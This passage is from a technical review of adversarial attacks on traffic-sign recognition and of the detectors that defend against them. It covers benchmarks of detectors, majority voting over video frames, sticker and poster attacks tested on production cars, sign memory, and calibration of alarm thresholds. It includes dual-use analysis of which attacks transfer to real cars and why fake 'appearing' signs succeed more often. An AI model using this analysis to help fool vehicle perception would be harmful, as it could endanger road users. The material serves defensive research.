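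Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one across 79 test datasets with new classes, noise, anomalies, gradual shifts and attacks. The original versions of all three methods were meant to notice unusual inputs, such as new classes. A faintly altered stop sign isn't unusual in that sense, so FGSM may have been the wrong test, but that can't fully explain the poor results because the benchmark also included unusual inputs.

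LeNet's small size could also have contributed, since its activations and outputs may hold too little information to reveal an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos, 2018) reports much better results with the same kind of network on handwritten digits. One of its methods takes the features LeNet computes just before its last layer and moves them closer to those of similar images. It then trains a second copy of the last layer on these smoothed features, using clean and attacked digits with their correct labels. The method flags a new image if the two last layers disagree about it.

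The test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked digits. Against an iterated form of FGSM, the detector caught 67% of attacks with a precision of 90%, which implies about 7% false alarms. Against DeepFool, it caught 84% with about 6% false alarms. Without the smoothing, the detection rates fell to 51% and 69%. With smoothing, most errors were missed attacks, but the miss and false-alarm rates added up to 40% at most. They would add up to 100% if the alarms were unrelated to the attacks, so the alarms clearly depended on the attacks.

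Detection can therefore work with a small network. However, digits are clean white strokes on a black background, and the method, unlike ALOOC, the box monitor and ODIN, learned from examples of attacks. The same network could well give less useful features on photographed signs.

### NoiseCAM and its explanation maps

*NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) uses class activation maps, which are heatmaps of the image areas that support a network's predicted label. Researchers normally use them to see why a network gave a particular answer. For a speed limit of 30, most of the heat should be on the digits. NoiseCAM computes two maps from the same layer and subtracts one from the other, which is meant to leave only the effect of an attack.

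Both maps start from the layer's activations. A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and g_k(i, j) is the gradient, or how much the predicted label's score would rise if that activation rose slightly.

- GradCAM++ combines the positive gradients of a channel into one weight, w_k, and applies it everywhere on the map.
- LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, equal to its gradient if positive and zero otherwise.

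NoiseCAM subtracts the local weight from the global one:

M(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k (w_k − ReLU(g_k(i, j))) · A_k(i, j) )

Suppose a channel responds to dark curves and has a global weight of 0.6. On the digits, its activation is 3 and the gradient is 0.6, so it adds (0.6 − 0.6) × 3 = 0 to the map. An attack also triggers the channel at the rim of the sign, again with an activation of 3. The predicted label doesn't depend on that spot, so the gradient there is 0 and the channel adds (0.6 − 0) × 3 = 1.8, which makes the rim bright on the map.

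A real dark curve in the background, such as a branch, could light up in the same way. Tan and colleagues argue that the map should still stay blank for clean images and images with random noise. In their example, a photograph of a space shuttle, the map stayed blank with random noise but showed patches of noise after an attack.

Their alarm rule flags an image if the map contains more than three clusters. They developed it on VGG-16, a large network that takes 224-by-224-pixel photographs. They generated the attacks with DLFuzz, a program that searches for changes that produce a wrong label and activate as many neurons as possible. For comparison, they made random noise with the same average and standard deviation as each attack, which is a stricter control than clean images alone.

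### NoiseCAM on German signs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested NoiseCAM on GTSRB in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*. Their classifier had three convolutional blocks, took 32×32-pixel images and correctly classified 90.3% of the clean test signs. They used FGSM with budgets from 0.01 to 0.10 to attack signs it had classified correctly. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded at the larger budgets.

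Pan and colleagues also replaced the alarm rule, which had counted clusters. They gave each map one score for how strongly it is concentrated in its brightest points, and set the threshold at the median score of signs with random noise added.

The median is a poor alarm threshold because half of those noisy signs score above it. The rule therefore falsely flags about 50% of noisy but unattacked signs, however good the score is. Tan and colleagues instead used the median to judge whether an attack disturbed a given layer more than random noise typically does, which is a reasonable use.

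The next table gives false alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates, assuming equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images. NoiseCAM's published figures fit this assumption closely.

| Attack detector and test | Detection rate | Implied false alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM, FGSM with ε = 0.01 | 45.2% | About 42% | 0.52 |
| NoiseCAM, FGSM with ε = 0.10 | 32.3% | About 26% | 0.53 |
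| NoiseCAM, separate overall test | 38.1% | About 50% | 0.392 |
| Low-confidence rule, all four budgets | Above 90% | Between 56% and 86% | 0.78 to 0.83 |

In the separate test in the January 2026 preprint, the median rule caused false alarms on half of the unattacked images.

NoiseCAM's detection rate fell as the attack grew stronger, but its false alarm rate fell even more and its AUC hardly changed. The threshold probably became stricter relative to all the scores, either because stronger noise moved the median or because it changed the scores of the unattacked images. The lower detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that stronger attacks were harder to detect. With an AUC of 0.53, NoiseCAM could barely distinguish attacked images from unattacked ones.

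The AUC of 0.392 is below 0.5, so attacked images tended to score lower than unattacked ones. Pan and colleagues also describe example maps in which the attack lowered the peaks and spread the heat out slightly, which lowers a score that measures concentration. Their rule raises an alarm when the score is high, but in that test it may have needed to flag low scores instead. Reversing it would give an AUC of 0.608, which is still poor and would need checking on new images.

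### Why the simple confidence rule did better

The low-confidence rule needs much less computation than NoiseCAM and separated attacked images from clean ones far better. Pan and colleagues describe its overall accuracy, 57% to 67%, as lower than that of the explanation methods, but NoiseCAM reached only 52% to 53%. The rule's weakness was its false alarms, which a different threshold could have reduced. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 allows a threshold that misses about 28% of attacks and flags about 28% of clean signs. Those error rates are still too high for a car, but they mean far fewer false alarms than 90% detection with most clean signs flagged.

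FGSM is also an easy test for this rule, which would probably do worse against PGD because PGD tends to produce more confident errors.

The subtraction in NoiseCAM seems to have added little. The GradCAM++ map alone gave an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55, about the same as NoiseCAM. This may be because w_k sums gradients over the whole map and can be much larger than the gradient at any one position, so subtracting the local weight changes little.

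Pan and colleagues blame the small images, the changing brightness, the shallow network and the noise already present in GTSRB. The small images are a plausible cause. If each of the three blocks halves the width of the map, the last block works on a map of only 8 by 8 positions, where the digits and the rim are hard to tell apart. Since they changed the network, the images, the attack and the alarm rule all at once, we can't tell from their results how much each change mattered. Running the original cluster rule on the same signs would have been useful.

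### Differences between kinds of sign

A detector's overall AUC can be close to 0.5 even when its AUC varies widely between signs. Pan and colleagues computed NoiseCAM's AUC separately for each of the 43 classes under FGSM at ε = 0.10.

| Result | Signs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Vehicles over 3.5 tonnes prohibited, speed limit 60, no passing | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Worst | Speed limit 20, road work, keep left | Near or below 0.35 |

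Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 70 did better than average. Warning signs with several graphic elements, such as those for double curves, bumpy roads and ice or snow, tended to do badly. This is a concern because these signs mark places where a mistake could be dangerous.

Pan and colleagues propose two causes. Signs with a bold ring and one central symbol may produce more stable maps than signs with busy pictures, and the network may respond more consistently to signs that appeared often in its training data.

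Two pairs of signs support the second cause. The 20 speed-limit sign looks almost the same as the 60 sign, and "keep left" is a mirror image of "keep right". The 20 and "keep left" signs had the worse results, and both are much rarer in GTSRB. The training set has 210 images of the 20 sign and 1,410 of the 60 sign, and 300 of "keep left" and 2,070 of "keep right". But road work, one of the worst signs, has 1,500 training images, while the 3.5-tonne sign, one of the best, has only 420. Frequency can't explain those two results, but the design of the signs might.

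Some of the spread between classes may be due to chance. GTSRB's test set has only 60 images of the 20 km/h sign, and at 30 images per physical sign, they show just two signs. A shadow, bent edge or other unusual feature on either one could change the result for the whole class. The classes ranked in much the same order at every attack strength, but this is weak evidence that the differences are real because every test used the same signs and network.

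An AUC of 0.35 is as far from chance as 0.65, but in the opposite direction, so the attacks may still have left a trace. Attacked images tended to score lower than clean ones for the signs with the lowest AUCs, and higher for those with the highest. A single rule that flags high scores would therefore help with some signs and do harm with others. If the reversal holds up on new images, a builder could use a separate rule for each class, but the classifier's label would have to select the rule, and that label is usually wrong on an attacked image.

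### Reconstruction errors in later tests

Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, also found one-sided errors in an attack detector for GTSRB. Their classifier was right on 98.8% of clean test signs, so a weak classifier did not cause these errors. They attacked it with FGSM and PGD, using perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.1, and built two detectors based on reconstruction.

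One detector reconstructs the image and flags large reconstruction errors. It worked badly at small perturbation budgets, but at a budget of 0.1 it caught 93.9% of attacks with a precision of 94.9%. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, that would mean flagging about 5% of the clean ones. The other detector reconstructs the activations of the last convolutional layer. Its detection rate rose from 72% to 100% as the attacks grew stronger, but it also flagged about 70% of clean images.

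At the lower end of that range, the activation detector flagged 72% of the attacked signs and about 70% of the clean ones, so it did little better than guessing. The smallest budget is unrealistic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level in an ordinary image file, and rounding would erase it.

The result at 0.1 is more promising. The detector caught every attack with 70% false alarms, which resembles the last row of the bell-curve example, where a good score has a badly placed threshold. Martinović and colleagues found that the attacks' activations differed from those of clean signs by an average of 5% at a budget of 0.001, 81% at 0.02 and 176% at 0.1. With differences that large, a higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms and miss few attacks.

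They consider 70% false alarms acceptable because a missed attack could lead to unsafe driving, while a false alarm leads only to a cautious response, such as asking the driver to take over. That rate is hard to accept for a car that passes dozens of signs on an ordinary trip, because a driver who had to step in for most of them would soon ignore the alarm or switch it off.

### Six larger networks and four sign collections

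The broadest later test is in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Gasimov (2026) attacked six classifiers on four sign collections and compared several standard attack detectors. Every attack used a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 levels in an image file, which is more than three times the usual 8/255.

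The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the six classifiers. Synset is a collection of computer-generated signs. The variational autoencoder is a reconstruction method that Gasimov trained on clean signs. A normalising flow is a network that learns how probable each image is among clean signs and flags improbable ones.

| Attack detector | GTSRB, FGSM | GTSRB, PGD | Synset, FGSM | Synset, PGD |
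|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.81–0.95 | 0.51–0.82 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.19–0.83 |
| ODIN | 0.76–0.95 | 0.46–0.81 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.14–0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94–0.96 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.61–0.62 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57 |
| Normalising flow on the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

These results show that standard attack detectors can do better than random on signs. Under FGSM, ODIN separated attacked German signs from clean ones fairly well on all six networks. This makes it more likely that a badly placed threshold, using LeNet, or both caused much of the problem in the 2021 benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance did well throughout, so activations can also reveal digital attacks on signs, even though the box monitor failed.

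PGD changed the results for detectors that use the classifier's outputs. On Synset, ODIN's AUC under PGD was below 0.30 for five of the six classifiers, so it usually scored attacked signs as more normal than clean ones. This is probably because PGD fooled these classifiers on nearly every image and made them very confident in the wrong labels. At any ordinary threshold, ODIN would miss most of these attacks. Under FGSM, its AUC for the same classifiers was at least 0.89. Whether a detector tends to miss attacks or flag clean signs can therefore depend on the attack as well as the dataset.

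Results for reconstruction-based detectors conflict. Gasimov's variational autoencoder was barely better than chance on GTSRB, while the image autoencoder of Martinović and colleagues caught most attacks at the same budget. They used different networks and training settings, and probably different image sizes, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. A published result for one autoencoder is therefore a poor guide to how another will perform.

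The same thesis also reports results for an energy score. Under FGSM on GTSRB, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.89 for five classifiers but only 0.05 for CNN-STN, the sign-specific network. An AUC that low means the score separates attacked signs from clean ones almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. For the same network, the low-confidence rule had an AUC of 0.95, so the two AUCs add up to about 1, as they do on the other three collections.

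This would happen if the last layer of CNN-STN output log-softmax scores instead of raw logits. Gasimov computed the energy at a temperature of 5, and with such outputs the formula gives uncertain images a lower energy, which the detector treats as normal. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, but a builder can check for the problem in minutes by looking at the last layer and testing whether known attacks score higher than clean signs.

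The normalising flow had the best results, although the large noise budget of 25 levels made the attacks easier to detect. Noise that strong is visible on a sign, and Gasimov tested no stickers or other physical attacks. The best input also depended on the dataset. Gasimov recommends using the image alone, arguing that adding the classifier's activations did not improve detection in the great majority of tests and needs far more computation. On GTSRB, which contains German signs, adding them lowered the AUC for every network and attack. But on LISA and on DFG, a collection of Slovenian signs, adding activations from an early layer raised it for five of the six networks under both FGSM and PGD. On DFG with ResNet18, the AUC under PGD rose from 0.84 to almost 1.00.

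## From single images to a whole drive past the sign

Most published error rates are for single pictures of a sign, but a car photographs the same sign many times. At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, a camera that first makes out a sign at 40 metres takes about 72 pictures before the car passes it. An attack detector can combine its results from these pictures, which cancels out occasional errors but can make frequent ones worse. Many cars also store a sign once they have read it, which makes some attacks much harder and others much easier.

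### Voting over frames

Kaur and colleagues turned VisionGuard, which classifies each image twice and compares the scores, into a video detector called VisionGuard* by adding a majority vote. VisionGuard* runs VisionGuard on every frame in a sliding window and raises an alarm if at least half of the frames are classified as attacked. Any other single-image detector can take VisionGuard's place. The vote takes around 10 millionths of a second, so it adds almost nothing to the computing time.

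Anyone reproducing the method should resolve a mismatch in the published formula, which adds up the verdicts on the current frame and T earlier ones but divides by T instead of T + 1. With T = 10, five alarms in 11 frames are enough to pass the vote, which makes short votes more prone to false alarms.

Voting helps if the single-frame verdicts are right more often than wrong and their errors are independent. Let p be the probability that one verdict is right and L the number of frames. On average, pL verdicts are right, and the vote can fail only if the number of right verdicts drops to L/2 or below. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent results strays that far from its average:

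P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 2 · exp(−L(2p − 1)² / 2)

A single frame is wrong with probability 1 − p. The vote is certain to do better if the bound is below that, and solving for L gives the condition that Kaur and colleagues state:

L > 2 · ln(2 / (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 2 × 1.609 / 0.04, or about 80.5, so 81 frames are enough. For p = 0.9, it is 2 × 2.996 / 0.64, or about 9.4. A figure caption in the paper gives 40.24 and 4.69 instead, about half the correct values.

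The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. With p = 0.6 and 81 independent frames, it guarantees only that the vote is right at least about 60% of the time, while the exact figure is about 97%. Even a vote over three such frames is more accurate than a single frame. The next table gives the exact accuracy of a majority vote over independent frames.

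| Accuracy on one frame | 3 frames | 11 frames | 31 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 87% |
| 34% | 27% | 13% | 3% |

Adding frames makes the vote more likely to match the more common verdict. If most verdicts are wrong, as in the last row, the vote is wrong more often than a single-frame verdict.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. A detector that is right on 95% of clean signs and 34% of attacked ones has an accuracy of 64.5% on a balanced test set, but on an attacked sign the vote would almost always be wrong. A real sign is either clean or attacked, so the accuracy has to exceed 50% on clean and attacked signs separately, and on each type of sign.

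### Videos of stickered signs

Kaur and colleagues tested the vote on videos of real stop, yield and 35 mph signs, some clean and some with RP2 stickers. They filmed in daylight with a smartphone at 30 frames a second, starting about 15 metres from the sign. An object detector picked out the frames that contained a sign. They compared VisionGuard with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how unusual the activations are, and the entropy-based method, which checks whether denoising changes the label.

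The table gives the share of frames that each method judged correctly with LISA-CNN as the classifier. In the "all frames" columns, each verdict is a vote over every frame of the video up to that point.

| Method | Sign | Clean, one frame | Clean, all frames | Attacked, one frame | Attacked, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | Stop | 87.4% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| VisionGuard | 35 mph | 85.4% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
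| VisionGuard | Yield | 92.6% | 100% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Mahalanobis | Stop | 97.4% | 99.8% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 35 mph | 72.0% | 99.2% | 82.2% | 99.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Yield | 61.8% | 60.0% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Entropy | Stop | 86.8% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Entropy | 35 mph | 48.2% | 40.4% | 34.0% | 11.2% |
| Entropy | Yield | 95.8% | 99.6% | 68.5% | 77.2% |

In most rows, voting improved good single-frame results, in line with the theory. It made the entropy method worse on 35 mph signs. On single frames, that method flagged 52% of the clean signs and missed 66% of the attacked ones, which is worse than raising alarms at random. Voting over all frames increased these error rates to 60% and 89%.

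The Mahalanobis method was right on only about a third of the attacked yield signs, however many frames it used. Kaur and colleagues suspect that the activations for these stickers don't fit the Gaussian assumption. The threshold probably contributed too. To keep false alarms at 8%, they had chosen one that caught only 50% of the attacked signs in the tuning set. With a detection rate that close to half, a modest difference between sign types was enough to make the vote right for stop signs but wrong for yield signs. A builder who plans to use voting could accept more false alarms on single frames, as long as they stay well below half, and let the vote remove them.

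Some of the misses on yield signs were harmless, because LISA-CNN still read the sign correctly in 22.3% of the attacked frames, compared with less than 2% for stop and 35 mph signs.

The detectors' ranking changed with the classifier. With GTSRB-CNN, which the researchers could test only on US stop signs, the entropy method did best, and voting over all frames raised its accuracy on attacked signs from 86% to 98.3%. Voting raised VisionGuard's accuracy from 77.2% to 97.2%, while the Mahalanobis method stayed at about 50%. VisionGuard was the most consistent of the three, but its thresholds were tuned on signs with the same kind of stickers, so these results don't measure how well it would handle projected light or a different kind of patch.

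The videos were also filmed at roughly walking pace, covering 15 metres in an average of 12 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 1.1 seconds, which leaves about 32 frames at the same frame rate.

*AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for object detectors and a simulation in which a car approaches a stop sign with an adversarial patch while its software processes 20 frames a second. One version of the defence activates only after tracking the attacked sign over several frames. At higher speeds, fewer frames contained the sign, which made tracking harder to establish.

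### Why more frames can add little

The frames recorded as a car approaches a sign are not independent. They show the same stickers in the same light, the classifier is the same, and the sign's image grows by only a few per cent from one frame to the next. A detector fooled in one frame will therefore probably be fooled in the next.

In the extreme case, a detector is right in every frame for 60% of signs and wrong in every frame for the other 40%. Its accuracy is then 60% on single frames and remains 60% after a vote over any number of frames. The yield-sign results may reflect a similar pattern. With all frames, accuracy on attacked signs was 33.3% for the Mahalanobis method and 83.3% for VisionGuard, almost exactly one third and five sixths. These are the values to expect if each vote was right throughout some videos and wrong throughout the others.

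A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for milder cases. If the errors in any two of n frames have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. For 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is 30 / 15.5, or about two.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such clustering. In a simulator, they put computed patches on bus shelters and billboards and tested three driving models that combine images with language. They sampled 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart. In about 75% of frames, the models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, and the longest run of such errors averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames. Ten independent frames with a 75% error rate would give a longest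 run of about five. So the errors clustered, even at half-second intervals, although the high error rate alone explains much of the runs' length.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring the driving model's outputs to agree across three to five frames would not stop these attacks. A vote over an attack detector's outputs could still work, because an attack that lasts for many frames gives the detector more chances to detect it, provided the detector can detect that kind of attack at all.

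For testing, the number of separate drives past a sign matters much more than the number of frames. Five videos of 360 frames each are closer to five observations than to 1,800, and a confidence interval computed from 1,800 would be far too narrow. Frames taken at different distances and angles are likely to be less alike than consecutive ones, so a vote over ten frames spread along the drive towards the sign should be more reliable than a vote over the last ten. Kaur and colleagues also mention weighting the vote, such as towards frames close to the sign, but they didn't test it.

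### Attacks on four production cars

An attack on a sign also has to keep working throughout a car's approach, and few researchers have tested this on real cars. Wang and colleagues presented the largest such test at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, past signs carrying hiding attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars.

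They tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, the only ones known to transfer between object detectors in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three from the papers with advice from the original researchers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, making five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two source networks, there were 30 combinations. Each car drove past each altered sign three times, and an attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

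| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Sign still stored after 60 seconds out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit 25 | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers. The FTE paper reported the highest of those rates, 89.8%, and a successful attack on an unnamed production car, but FTE failed on all four cars in this test.

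These two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted frames in which an object detector missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole drives. A pattern that hides a sign in half the frames could easily fail on every drive.

The tests also took place at only 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where the researchers worked. At that speed, the cars took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. This gave them far more time to recognise each sign than they would have on a road, so the attacks might succeed more often in traffic. The bright afternoon sun, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, may also have affected the results.

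Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands. They tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and they added the fifth, which they didn't test, to keep the cars anonymous.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks failed so often. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present every time, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they pass it, a design the researchers call spatial memorization.

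With such a memory, one correct reading anywhere on the approach defeats a hiding attack, but a single false reading is enough for an appearing attack to put a sign into memory.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to read a sign. A hiding attack has to work at all 20, so one that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which is roughly seven times as likely.

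Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks, because all six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it did not store signs. Two attacks also hid stop signs from Car 2, which did store them, so those patterns must have worked almost continuously from 50 metres to the sign. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably explain much of the results.

### Success rates for a whole approach

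To estimate success on a whole drive without buying cars, Wang and colleagues derived two measures from ordinary frame-by-frame tests. Let d be the distance over which a system can normally detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the system can store it. The car then has d/(vt) chances to store the sign. The tester divides the distance into n equal segments and measures the attack's success rate f_i in each. The measures are

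SysHA = Π_i f_i^(d/(nvt)) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt)) for appearing attacks

The exponent is the number of chances in each segment. These measures can be far from the average over frames. For example, if an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, its average success rate is 50%. It would always succeed as an appearing attack but always fail as a hiding attack, because the car has already stored the sign by the time the attack starts working.

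Wang and colleagues also prove that an appearing attack never does worse than a hiding attack with the same success rate in every segment. In the simple case where all the rates equal x and the car has m chances, hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If m is at least 1, then xᵐ ≤ x and (1 − x)ᵐ ≤ 1 − x, so xᵐ + (1 − x)ᵐ ≤ 1, and therefore xᵐ ≤ 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With five chances at 50% each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

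The next table shows the hiding measure for attacks on stop signs. The researchers printed the patterns, measured them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames, full knowledge | SysHA, full knowledge | Average over frames, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
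| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 did better under transfer than with full knowledge because its transfer rates, though lower on average, were more even across distances. With full knowledge, it hid the sign in nearly every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that one low rate sharply reduced the product of the segment rates.

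SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version, and which does better depends on the measure. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the hiding version's average success rate over frames was about three times the appearing version's. Over the whole approach to the sign, the appearing version succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding version 45.1%. A refinement meant to make appearing attacks work at more distances raised the average success rate over frames from below 70% to above 80%, but raised the success rate over the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

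The storage time t has a large effect, but outsiders know only that it was at most one second in three of the cars. For RP2 with full knowledge at 30 mph, SysHA is about 15% if storing a sign takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second. Hiding attacks also succeed more often at higher speeds. Over 50 metres with a one-second storage time, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of the car's chances to store it succeeds on about 9% of drives at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph.

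Both formulas multiply probabilities as if the segments were independent, as the theory behind majority voting does. If an attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, hiding is easier than SysHA indicates and appearing is harder than SysAA indicates. In the example with 20 chances, perfect dependence would return both attacks to their single-reading rates of 90% and 10%. The two successful attacks on car 2 worked on every drive, which suggests that dependence is strong in practice.

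The effects of attacks that make the system read one sign as another are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in memory. If it does, a misread speed limit takes effect only if the attack works in the last stretch before the sign. Otherwise the first reading counts, and the attack has to work from far away.

Memory also changes what an attack detector has to achieve. If the detector checks each reading before the car stores it and catches 90% of fake signs, at least one of 20 independent fake readings would still get through 88% of the time. Storing a sign only after a vote over several frames would reduce this risk but add a delay. At 25 frames a second, an 11-frame vote would take 0.44 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres.

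### Fake signs in newer tests

An appearing attack worked much better on production cars. Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign posters, which people mostly don't take for signs, on two commercial sign-recognition systems. They placed a poster in front of the car or at the roadside and drove past it ten times per set-up, clearing the car's memory after each run. The cars displayed the false sign, either a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "children crossing" warning, on 97% of the drives.

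Sign memory would predict the gap between 97% for appearing and 6.67% for hiding, but the gap is weak evidence for it because the attacks and set-ups differed. The speed-limit poster had already fooled an object detector in over 96% of single frames, so memory could have added little. The stop-sign poster at night is a better example because it worked in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memory could make it succeed on every drive. With five independent chances, the probability of at least one success would be 96%. The researchers didn't test this on a car at night, because their drives took place on a sunny afternoon.

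They also drove a simulated car towards fake stop signs, ten times for each attack. DiffSign made the car stop every time, and three older posters never did. In outdoor tests, an object detector reported the DiffSign poster as a stop sign from up to 30 metres away, but reported SIB, one of the older posters, only from about 15 metres. The distance at which an appearing attack works can therefore affect whether the car has time to react.

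A false reading doesn't always lead to a reaction, either. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian displays a patch to a driving program called SimLingo, which then consistently reports too many stop signs. Yet the car never stopped for a false sign in ten runs of each set-up. One false reading is enough for cars that store signs and act on them later, but it may not be enough for other designs.

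### Cars without a separate sign reader

Some experimental cars use end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images and other sensor data directly into steering, throttle and braking. Such a system needn't produce a sign crop or a label, so most detectors designed for sign classifiers lack the input they need. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack detector that needs only the camera images.

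They first measured how much attacks can harm two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. One attack uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image, another adds faint patterns that look like objects to a network, and a third uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture. A driving score from 0 to 100 combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

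Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only one frame in 11, or about two a second, still reduced it to 36. A few bad frames can lower the score sharply, and a slow majority vote would discard them as noise. But all the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres and vary a lot. Interfuser, for example, scored 100 in some interference tests but 74 without an attack.

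The attack detector, AD², looks at images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, 0.05 seconds apart. It works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers.
2. A transformer, a network that can compare all its inputs with each other, relates the left, centre and right views.
3. A second transformer relates the current moment to the previous one.
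4. A final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 pairs of moments from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every pair correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per pair on a graphics card.

AD² got its perfect score on the same three attacks it was trained on, in the same simulator. An attack it has never seen could well get past it, since a comparison method that looked for unusual images without learning from attacks caught all the blurred images but none of those with the faint patterns. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Zero false alarms among 1,780 clean pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean around 120 false alarms an hour at 20 pairs a second.

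All three attacks disturb the camera or its images rather than the sign, so the picture can change abruptly from one frame to the next or differ between cameras. A sticker stays in the same place on the sign and looks the same to every camera that can see it. Comparing successive frames is therefore a promising way to detect interference with the camera, but it probably does little against stickers and posters.

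Comparing two networks on the same frame may suit those attacks better. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of manipulation. This could expose a hiding attack even when the object detector returns no crop, as long as the segmentation network still finds the sign. The method would miss a pattern that fools both networks in the same way.

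## Setting the threshold and deciding what an alarm does

Clean signs are the best starting point for setting an attack detector's threshold, because a builder can collect more of them but can't know which attacks the car will meet.

### Calibrating on clean signs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside clean signs that played no part in training the classifier or the attack detector.
2. Choose the highest tolerable false alarm rate, α, before looking at any results on attacked signs.
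3. Compute the scores of the n calibration signs and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Measure the detection rate on attacked signs, and check the false alarm rate on more clean signs, using no images from the earlier steps.

With 999 calibration signs and a tolerable rate of 1%, k is 990, so nine of them score above the threshold. A new clean sign from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 10 in 1,000. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It works for any distribution of scores, but the 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 signs, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

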